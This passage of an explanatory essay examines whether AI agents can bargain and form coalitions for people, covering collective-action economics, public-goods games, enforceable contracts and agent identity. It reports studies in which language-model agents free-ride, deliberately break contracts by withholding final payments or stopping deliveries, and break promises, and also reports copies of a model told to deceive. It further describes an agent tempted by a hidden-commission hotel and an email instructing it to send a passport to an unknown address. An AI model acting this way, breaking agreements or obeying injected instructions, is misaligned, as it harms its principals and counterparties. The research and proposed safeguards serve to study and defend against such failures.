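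Large groups do much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance of reaching an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows.

For example, suppose the pollution would do either $100 or $300 of harm to each of Krier's 10,000 residents, with equal probability, and only the resident knows which. The total harm will be very close to $2 million. If the factory would gain $2.5 million from polluting, a deal would create about $500,000 of value. Residents who would suffer $300 of harm will refuse anything less. But those who would suffer $100 can also claim $300, and one false claim among 10,000 hardly affects whether the deal goes through. The factory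 would have to pay everybody $300, or $3 million in all, which is more than it would gain, so it gives up.

Krier imagines passengers' agents negotiating over whether an airline serves nuts, with each passenger's need accurately represented and compensated. But compensation gives a passenger with a mild allergy a reason to describe it as severe. Faster agents and cheaper messages do not remove this incentive to lie. Shahidi and colleagues likewise warn that agents may not make markets more efficient where there are externalities or private information.

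Agents could help when a claim can be proved. An agent could pass on a doctor's certificate that a child has asthma, so nobody has to take the parents' word for it. Krier proposes protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. These proofs could also make some claims harder to fake, but they would be of little use for finding out how much someone values the view from their kitchen.

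### Joining is a choice

Even if everyone were honest, some people might prefer to stay out of the bargaining. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that in a truly voluntary agreement, people first decide whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain with each other.

Suppose 30 households would each gain $600 from a flood wall that costs $12,000. Households that join a group split the cost, and the rest get the protection for free. Twenty members would only break even, so assume the group builds the wall if at least 21 join. With exactly 21 members, each pays $571 and comes out $29 ahead. None of them will leave, because the others would then drop the project. The nine households outside the group gain the full $600 each, so every household would rather be one of those nine.

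If joining takes $30 worth of trouble, being one of the 21 is no longer worth it, and the group falls apart. In Dixit and Olson's own model, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient result. So agents could make bargaining much cheaper and the small remaining cost could still prevent a group from forming.

The households also have no obvious way to settle who stays out. If they decide independently and are all equally likely to join, each has about a one in ten chance of joining in equilibrium. The chance that 21 of the 30 join is then less than one in a trillion.

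Agents could make their pledges conditional on enough others pledging. If the pledges take effect at 21, each household still hopes the others will pay without it. If they take effect only when all 30 have signed, no household can benefit without paying, and each pays $400 for a benefit of $600. But any household can then block the wall by refusing to sign without a discount. In a group of 10,000, somebody would almost certainly hold out for a discount or not have an agent.

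Group size also matters in other models. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two parties always reach an efficient contract in their model, but that larger groups may not if participation is voluntary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the point to companies that replace workers with AI. Each company's layoffs reduce demand for the others' products, but none can see how far its rivals have automated, so they cannot enforce a joint promise to slow down. The paper notes that Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

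Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, are more hopeful about groups that need only a fraction of their members to make a costly effort. They find that a simple organisation of volunteers works almost as well as any honest scheme when the group is large. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls. This is more encouraging for a legal challenge that needs a few hundred backers, however big the town is, than for a land sale that needs every signature.

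### Deals that fall apart

A group that has formed may still lose members to better offers, as happened with the households and the small van. The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used this problem in 1981 to challenge Coase's theorem, and Coase repeats the figures from their example in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* before replying. The example has two factories, A and B, that pollute a laundry, C.

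| Who works together | Joint profit per period |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three (the factories close and C pays them) | $40,000 |

As with the van, adding up the pairs shows that the three would need at least $41,000 to keep every pair from leaving. They have $40,000, so the core is empty.

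Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked through six rounds of firms abandoning one partner for another and found that their average profits settled at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. Closing the factories could give them $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so all three would gladly sign a long contract with penalties. In his example, a factory that reopened would pay the laundry a penalty of $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a deal with one factory that excluded the other, it would pay the excluded factory $20,000.

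This is a good answer if somebody can enforce the penalties. The three must also sign before any two of them sign a binding contract of their own, and agents that can close a deal in a second may make a race to sign first more likely.

The example is also a problem for the theorem because whether the factories close may depend on who holds the right, while the theorem implies that they should close in either case. If the factories were liable for their pollution, they would owe the laundry $16,000 for lost profit, more than the $15,000 they could earn together, so they would close without any negotiation.

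### Who starts with the rights

Krier agrees that bargaining needs a starting point and calls the choice of one constitutional. He would start with existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, he suggested an 11 p.m. curfew as one such starting point. Before 11, you would pay your neighbour to keep quiet, and after 11 your neighbour would pay you to put up with a party.

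Some disputes have no such rule to start from. Benzell brought up a colleague in a nearby office who does not shower. Krier leaned towards letting the colleague be, because he thought a smell does no real harm, but both hosts objected that it did. Until somebody settles whether the smell counts as harm, it is unclear which agent should offer the other money. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, add that starting rights can affect how well the bargaining works, as well as who gains from it.

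Wealth can also affect the outcome of bargaining. Suppose that a poor family could pay at most $50 a month for clean air but would want $300 a month to give it up, and that polluting their street is worth $100 a month to a factory. If the factory has the right to pollute, the family cannot pay enough to stop it. If the family has the right to clean air, the factory will not pay the $300 they would want for it. Both results count as efficient. Krier gives a similar example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

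He also hopes that coalitions would protect poor districts. He writes that polluters are more likely to get away with building a factory in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a rich resort area near New York, even when building in the favela does more harm to society. A coalition could at least win the favela's residents some compensation. But if they would accept $200 each and people in the Hamptons want $20,000, the factory will still go to the favela.

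Krier suggests vouchers as one remedy. Governments or charities could give everyone credits for computing power or a basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. He expects the differences between agents to shrink anyway, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Stronger models did get better prices in Project Deal, so for now the vouchers would have to buy good agents. Even then, some people would still have more money to bargain with than others.

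Equal votes address this more directly. Krier distinguishes negotiations settled by money from those in which everyone has an equal say, such as negotiations over neighbourhood character. But when he discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building, he calls it a simple matter of economics and has the developer buy out every homeowner. Somebody has to decide which questions can be settled with money, and richer and poorer people will disagree about that.

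Voting also removes the need for unanimity. If a majority of the 10,000 residents could bind the rest, the factory might offer everyone $240. It would spend $2.4 million and still be better off. But the residents who suffer $300 of harm would each lose $60, whether or not they had agreed. This is the kind of decision a town council makes rather than a Coasean bargain, and it fits Olson's view that large groups often depend on compulsion.

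Krier leaves compulsion to the state, which he calls the "framework guarantor". It would define rights, run the courts and make the delivery company pay the clean-air fee that its agent had agreed to. It would also ban some acts outright, because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. He recognises that a government can break its own promises, since no outside court can hold it to them. He answers that public records of every deal would make expropriation and bribery easier to see, which may deter a government more if it fears its voters.

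Copyright licensing is a current test of whether agents can organise large groups of people. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. Individual illustrators and novelists have much less to bargain with. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for them, under supervision in case the agents conflict or collude. This should be easier than organising a town against a factory, because an agent can withhold a licence from a company that does not pay. But if courts decide that AI companies may train on published work without permission, the creators' agents will have much less to sell.

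### What gets lost when bargaining is easy

Some of the effort that agents would save is useful. In a comment on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, a reader points out that people show they care by overcoming an obstacle. A councillor who sees forty residents come to a meeting in the rain can tell that they care about the issue, which 10,000 messages from agents would not show. As with job applications, a fee could restore some of that information but would be harder on people with little money.

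Another reader doubts that companies would want to negotiate with every customer's agent, even if refusing lost them some business, and expects bottlenecks as attempts at bargaining multiply. The reader proposes fairly large intermediary institutions instead. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* also warns that scaling up agents' bargaining brings more coordination problems. A residents' association that bargained for everyone would reduce the number of negotiations, but it would also bring back some of the politics Krier hoped to avoid.

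### Language models in public-goods games

Olson assumed that group members act in their own interest, but language models may not. Researchers test this with public-goods games. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token returns 1.6 to the group but 0.4 to the player who gave it. People usually contribute less over repeated rounds.

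Language models mostly do not reduce their contributions over repeated rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports complete results for eleven models in such a game. In the first round, eight contributed about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. Seven had raised their contributions, three were contributing exactly what they had at the start, and only one had cut back as people typically do.

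This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to pay for a flood wall, but the models were much less alike in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. People cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time in most studies. Every model either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also finds differences between providers and between generations of models. A group's success may therefore depend on which agents its members use, and a generous agent may end up covering a selfish one's share.

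Greater reasoning ability may not make agents more cooperative. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models became free riders in public-goods games. But it also cites a finding that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group that misses a funding target may lose everything.

Those who share a resource are often tempted to take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each agent decides how much to catch, and the stock recovers only if they leave enough behind. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another and when they considered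 what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) suggests that models that free-ride in games may do the same in real multi-agent systems. Agents that act for people can also be told to free-ride. A model may contribute generously by default, but a resident who wants a flood wall without paying for it can instruct the model not to contribute.

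## Making agreements between agents binding

An agent that puts its principal first will leave a coalition as soon as leaving serves its principal better. A coalition therefore needs commitments, which are promises that others can rely on because breaking them is impossible or would leave the breaker worse off. Commitments matter most when members must spend money or effort long before they benefit. A family that has paid a builder in advance has little leverage if he then asks for more money, which economists call the hold-up problem. Similarly, households A and B might rewire their garages for a joint battery order, only for C to drop out.

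A builder who cheats his customers may lose future business. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that reputation restrains AI agents less, because people can create and delete them at will. A household whose agent broke a promise could send a new one. Ye and Tan (2026) conclude in *Agent Contracts* that sanctions don't work on agents that exist for a single task. They propose software that stops an agent when it reaches a limit on money, computing or time, and cite a case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. Such limits contain the damage but do not make an agent keep its promises. Many commitment devices therefore put the principal's money at stake, because the household, unlike its agent, still has a bank account and an address.

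### How much binding agreements add

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never cooperated. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

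The researchers then changed the rules. In one version the same players met repeatedly, and in another they changed partners but could see each partner's record. In a third, players could delegate to a mediator that followed a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. In a fourth, they could sign a contract that moved points between them based on their actions, so that a free rider might owe each of the others a point. The models themselves drafted the mediators' plans and the contracts and voted on them.

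| Rule added to the game | Share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Records of past behaviour | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, rational players could cooperate fully under any of these added rules, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. But players may all reject a contract and defect, and then none could do better by changing only its own choice. Contracts also spread the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, received 114% of what it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude received 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous.

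The game software transferred the points automatically. Outside a game, somebody has to hold the money and decide who gets it.

### Deposits and penalties

Escrow is money that a third party holds until the parties meet an agreed condition. In the example with the small van, a $6 fee for leaving was enough to keep the three households together, and escrow provides a way to collect that fee. Each household deposits $6 before the agents ask for a quote and gets it back when the batteries arrive. If A and B leave, the third party gives their $12 to C.

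A selfish member keeps its promise only if

*q* × *D* ≥ *g*,

where *D* is the deposit, *q* is the chance that the holder finds out about a breach and keeps the deposit, and *g* is the gain from breaking the promise. If the holder would notice only half of all breaches, the deposit has to be $12 instead of $6.

Deposits tie up money, which matters little for a battery order but could exclude poorer households from a ten-year contract. They also depend on the holder's judgment. If the installer cancels and A and B then order elsewhere, C gains $12 by persuading the holder that A and B left before the cancellation. The holder could give forfeited deposits to a charity instead, but then C would get no compensation when A and B really do leave.

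### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Deposits keep an existing group together, but they do not start one. An assurance contract can help because each pledge binds only if enough others also pledge, as on many crowdfunding sites. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the idea with a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps gains 900 if the dike is finished and loses 100 if too few others help. A resident who stays at home gains 950 if the others finish it and nothing if they don't.

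Residents may therefore stay away because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free-ride. If the mayor starts work only once enough people have gathered at the town hall, nobody's effort is wasted, but residents still do better by staying at home. If the mayor starts only once everyone has come, nobody can free-ride. But residents who expect someone to be missing then have no reason to go, and by staying at home they make that expectation come true.

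Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who pledged if the pledge drive fails. Suppose ten households share a lane, and clearing it of snow is worth $10 to each. An organiser who can have it cleared for $50 offers to do so for $8 per household if all ten pledge. If anyone declines, the organiser cancels the job and pays $1 to each household that pledged.

| | All nine others pledge | At least one other declines |
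|---|---|---|
| Household pledges | $10 − $8 = $2 | $1 |
| Household declines | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better whatever the others do, so no agent needs to trust or predict its neighbours. If everyone pledges, the organiser collects $80 and earns $30. If the drive fails, the organiser owes at most $9, because at most nine households have pledged. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards cost, here $5 per household. The offer depends on escrow, since otherwise the organiser might not pay the bonuses and a household might not pay its $8. Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

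If the organiser instead goes ahead with only seven pledges, the $56 they bring in still covers the cost. Everyone can use the cleared lane, including the households that did not pay.

| Number of other households that pledge | Household pledges | Household declines |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | $1 | $0 |
| Six | $2 | $0 |
| Seven or more | $2 | $10 |

Pledging is no longer always better, because a household that expects seven others to pledge gains $8 more by declining. In the stable outcomes, exactly seven households pledge and the other three benefit without pledging. There are 120 ways to choose the seven, and every household would rather be one of the other three. If the agents decide independently and are all equally likely to pledge, each pledges about 54% of the time in equilibrium, and the drive succeeds only about 24% of the time. The bonus still helps, because without it the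 drive would succeed about 2% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium. The organiser could make pledging the best choice again by naming seven households and going ahead only if all of them pledge, but would then be deciding who gets a clear lane for free.

Requiring everyone to pledge lets a single household stop the project. A household that values the clear lane at only $5 will decline if it expects the others to pledge, because it would lose $3 by joining them. Its refusal also costs the organiser $9 in bonuses. A large town will nearly always have at least one such household. Tabarrok also models people whose values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The organiser then profits most by requiring about half of them to accept, and the drive succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

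For a similar reason, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that these contracts can raise much money. Its author suggests that advanced AI might help by better predicting what people value. The households' agents would have that information, but if the organiser used it to set prices, they would have a reason to understate how much the households value the project. Free riding, at least, disappears if the organiser can exclude people who don't pay, as with a toll bridge. Pledging is then the best choice for everyone who values the project at more than its price, however many pledges it needs, though people who value it at less may still decline.

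### Programs that read each other

Agents might not need an organiser if each could check in advance how the others will act. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, builds on a 2004 idea by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing an action.

In a typical prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, each gets 3. A player who switches to a different program causes the other program to defect and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

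But cooperating only with programs whose code is identical is very brittle, because one extra blank space turns cooperation into defection. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate the other program to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. One remedy is for each to cooperate without running a simulation in, say, 5% of cases and otherwise to copy what the simulated opponent does. The chain of simulations then ends in cooperation after about 20 steps on average. Against a program that always defects, this one defects 95% of the time. A coalition would need the approach to work for more than two players and when cooperation depends on private information, and *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends it to both cases.

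For a long time, analysing an opponent's code was harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament whose top finishers ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings.

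Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to cooperate honestly, some to deceive and some to maximise their score, then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the score maximisers took over. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but other outcomes can also be stable.

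An accuracy of 88% still means one mistake in every eight or nine programs, and the test covered only behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator. The agents could also rewrite their programs every ten rounds, so each commitment was short. A household's agent is a large neural network rather than a short script. Its principal could publish a small program that controls payments, but the neighbours would still need proof that this program is the one actually in use.

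### When agents break their contracts

Most agreements between people are in ordinary language. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make good agreements of this kind and keep them. A customer's agent and a caterer's agent negotiated meals, prices and payment dates for an eleven-week contract. In some versions, ingredient prices changed unpredictably, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each instructed to maximise its own side's returns.

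The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of those deals could be expected to leave at least one side worse off than no deal. They did well when conditions were predictable but much worse otherwise. Unless prompted, they did not include clauses for setbacks, such as one lowering the payment if a delivery fell short.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep contracts by running 4,860 games based on 180 ready-made contracts. Some of the partners were programs that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke their contracts with these partners in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Its returns were about 6% higher than those of a program that kept the contract. One Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering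 once the payments still due no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, which suggests that most breaches were not accidents. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Telling the agents not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But it also reduced their returns, in the suppliers' case to well below those of the honest program. Principals who care only about money therefore have a reason not to give such instructions, and a partner cannot see whether they gave them. Holding the last payment in escrow would have removed the customers' most common way to cheat, if somebody could confirm the deliveries.

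### Contracts that software enforces

Wyse and colleagues tested what happens when software carries out the agreement. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. An agent can promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing forces it to keep that promise.

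There were 80 boards. On 20 of them neither agent needed help, on 20 each needed two chips from the other, and on 40 only one agent did. Six models played against copies of themselves, first without contracts and then with three types:

- a coded list of squares, for which the software took the chip from the agent that had promised it
- an agreement in ordinary language, which another model consulted at each step to decide whether a promise applied
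- a coded agreement to hand over some of the points earned for reaching the goal

Without contracts, the agents broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. Contracts written as coded lists of squares raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded list, and only 46% with an agreement in ordinary language.

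The ordinary-language agreements did badly even though they covered an average of 2.6 steps per game, the same as the coded ones. The two agents together needed four steps, so they still had to make further deals. Agents with an ordinary-language agreement proposed half as many of these deals as agents with a coded one, and when they refused a deal, they usually gave the existing agreement as the reason. The vague wording may have led them to overestimate how much the agreement protected them.

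On the boards where only one agent needed help, the coded lists raised the weaker agent's score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger agent's. Enforcement made the agents keep their agreements, but those about points were often lopsided. On 39% of these boards, only one of the two agents was to receive any points from the other.

Each model played only with a copy of itself, in one two-player game, and most of the models were small or already old in 2026. The game software also recorded where every chip was. A contract for three batteries has no such complete record, so its enforcer would rely on someone's report that the batteries had arrived.

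ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project by Samuele Marro and his colleagues in which two agents negotiated an agreement, wrote code to enforce it and placed the code on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Marro says the resulting system "cannot be undermined". That is plausible for money held on the blockchain, but the code cannot make an installer turn up for a job. The team has shown this only with two agents and wants to try 10, 100 or 1,000 next. Larger groups would also have to choose their members and divide their gains, which are hard problems even with perfect enforcement.

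### Checking each action before it happens

Penalties come after a breach, when the harm may be impossible to undo. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose preventing the breach instead. The agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock, which controls everything the contract protects. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

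In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows only the consulate to receive the passport. The Airlock holds the passport and a fee of €300. If *C* stands for these conditions, the agency's agent must prove that

*C*(*s′*) holds for every state *s′* that the action could bring about.

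If the agent has already committed €900 and a hotel could charge up to €500 including fees, the total cannot exceed €1,400 and the proof is simple. If the hotel could charge €1,200, no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the agent finds the proof and the family only has to trust the checker and the system around it.

In the example, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5. Later the agent gets an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agent also claims its fee too early and gets nothing. Once the agent has booked the hotels and the consulate has granted the visa,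 the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold the last payment as the catering customers did. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, and wrote the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The result depends on assumptions about everything except the agent, several of which concern facts that software cannot observe. For example, a booking record may show that a hotel sent a confirmation, but not that it will keep the room. Whether a hotel suits a family is a matter of judgment, so the parties agree in advance on a model that rates hotels from photos and reviews, but a hotel can tailor its description to get a higher rating. If the agent runs on an outside company's servers, that company may see any information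 the agent receives.

The contract may also be wrong. One that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having other agents draft the terms, explain them in plain language and look for absurd results the terms would permit. They have not yet tested how well people and agents could use the system in practice.

The Airlock can block a forbidden action, but it cannot make an agent do the work. It also controls only what the parties place in it. If the three households deposited their payments for the batteries, it could pay the installer on proof of three deliveries, or refund everyone if that proof had not arrived by a deadline. It could not stop A and B from ordering elsewhere with other money, and somebody would still have to check that the batteries work. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed the system for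 one agent under one contract, so it would have to be extended to handle a coalition.

### Binding threats and bad bargains

Commitment devices make threats as well as promises believable. When the developer offers to buy all three plots, household C's agent could lock itself into refusing any share below 60%. If A and B know it cannot change course, they do better to split the remaining 40% than to lose the sale. Each agent then has a reason to lock itself in first, and if two do so at once, the families may be unable to rescue the sale.

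Programs that read each other can also support very unequal deals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player could submit a program that defects 60% of the time if the other player always cooperates, and every time otherwise. If the second player accepts and always cooperates, the first averages 4.2 points and the second 1.2. The second still does better by accepting, because refusing would bring at most 1 point. Together they earn 5.4 points, less than the 6 they would earn if both always cooperated, so the deal is wasteful as well as unfair.

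One response is to enforce only agreements that every party has accepted. The Airlock would then hold the households' deposits for a joint order but would not help C bind itself to an ultimatum. This would stop the crudest threats, unless C's agent found another host or was designed to be stubborn. It would do little to prevent lopsided bargains, because a weak party may accept a bad deal when the alternative is worse.

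Consent also does not protect people outside the agreement. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no business, because its rivals' prices fall at once, so every shop does best to charge what a monopolist would, even though the promise looks good for customers. Competition law deals with such arrangements, but a court's refusal to enforce an agreement matters less when software enforces it instead.

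Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that certain contracts should need extra approval or disclosure before they can use an Airlock, and that hosts could limit what the Airlock may control. They acknowledge that this raises questions of authority and confidentiality. These safeguards would also work only if hosts could not compete by scrutinizing contracts less, but the design lets anyone run an Airlock. Licensing hosts would help, but it would give the licensing body power over which groups can form.

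Deadlines and exit fees can limit the damage from a bad bargain. A household that can leave a ten-year contract for a fixed fee cannot lose more than that fee by staying too long. But the fee has to be high enough to deter members from leaving whenever a slightly better offer appears. This fee is easy to set for the battery order, because the agents know that a household gains $6 by leaving. It is harder to set for a ten-year contract whose value may change, because a fee that keeps the group together in one year may trap a household in a bad deal in another.

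## How agents find, identify and vet one another

A deposit or a contract restrains a household only if the other members know which household they are dealing with. Neighbours on one lane already know each other, but Household D has just moved to a new town, knows nobody there and wants partners for a joint battery order. D's agent has to find households that want the same thing, check that each agent it deals with acts for one of them and is authorised to commit that household's money, and judge whether the household will keep its word. It should do this without telling strangers what D can afford or when D's house will be empty.

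### Finding candidates

Many agents can now describe themselves in a common format. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in 2025. It defines an Agent Card, a small file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Its developers finalized version 1.0 in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August. According to the A2A Project, an agent can find another agent's card at a standard address on a website it already knows or in a curated catalogue.

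The first is no use to D, whose possible partners are families without websites. The second needs a catalogue of people who want batteries, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that A2A has no standard registry. Anyone can start a catalogue, but a household listed in one may not appear in the others. A 2026 draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists four competing discovery schemes that use domain names and others that don't.

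A long catalogue may also contain few usable partners. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026 for registering agents on blockchains. By mid-May, people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Nearly half of the Ethereum registrations came in batches.

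Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their messages to the attacker. Version 1.0 therefore specifies how to sign a card digitally. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved the card's exact text, but it does not identify the holder. A dishonest agent can also sign its own false card.

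### Whom the agent acts for

D's agent needs somebody it trusts to vouch that a key belongs to a household. A bank or a council could sign a digital credential stating that the key belongs to a resident of the town, and D's agent could check the signature. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares this to the checks banks make on new customers, hence the nickname "know-your-agent". *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it, so others can trace who is responsible.

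Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the technical standards for such credentials are mature, but nobody has taken on the job of issuing them to agents everywhere. They point to Let's Encrypt, which solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A company can issue credentials to the agents on its own platform, but it has no incentive to vouch for agents that people run themselves.

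Credentials must also stop working when a family moves away or a thief copies the family's key. Without a central provider, no one can reliably warn everyone who might still accept the old credential, so current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly. Quick expiry suits a battery order better than a ten-year contract, because an agent would have to keep renewing its credential throughout the contract.

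### What the agent may agree to

An agent that really acts for household E may still lack authority to order a battery. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) proposes signed grants that state what an agent may do and form a chain when one agent passes work to another. For example, E might allow its agent to spend up to $8,000 on a battery. That agent could then hire a specialist agent to compare installers but give it no authority to spend money.

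If the specialist offers to join D's group, D's agent traces the signatures from the specialist to E, and from E to an issuer that D trusts. It accepts the offer only if the signatures are valid, nobody has withdrawn a grant and the whole chain authorises the action. Here the check fails because the specialist is authorised to compare batteries but not to buy them. *AIP* (2026) reports that A2A has no such check built in, so when one agent delegates a task to another, the protocol does not verify the first agent's authority or limit the second's.

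Some of this is already in use for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues explain that it lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three other systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's signed mandate to the contents of a particular transaction, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

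A payment mandate can prove that E approved this battery at this price. A coalition needs to know more, such as whether E has agreed to pay extra if another household drops out. It also needs to know that E's agent has not promised the same $8,000 to three groups, since each could see a valid mandate. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against the principal's total limit before anyone relies on the promise. Once one group had reserved the $8,000, the next group's check would fail. But this works only if all the groups consult the same record, and whoever keeps that record learns a lot about E's plans.

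An agent with a valid mandate can still lose control of its principal's passwords. In one design surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a custodian holds the passwords instead of the agent and carries out only requests that match the agent's permissions. A stranger then cannot trick the agent into revealing the passwords.

### Whether the agent is reliable

None of these credentials shows whether E pays on time. Agents could consult ratings from earlier partners, but the ERC-8004 registries let anyone except an agent's owner or operators rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Reviewers also used different scales, and some entered an agent's revenue as its rating.

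The registries set practically no limit on how high or low a rating can be. An attacker who wants to move an agent's average from *m* to *t* after *n* ratings needs only one more rating, of

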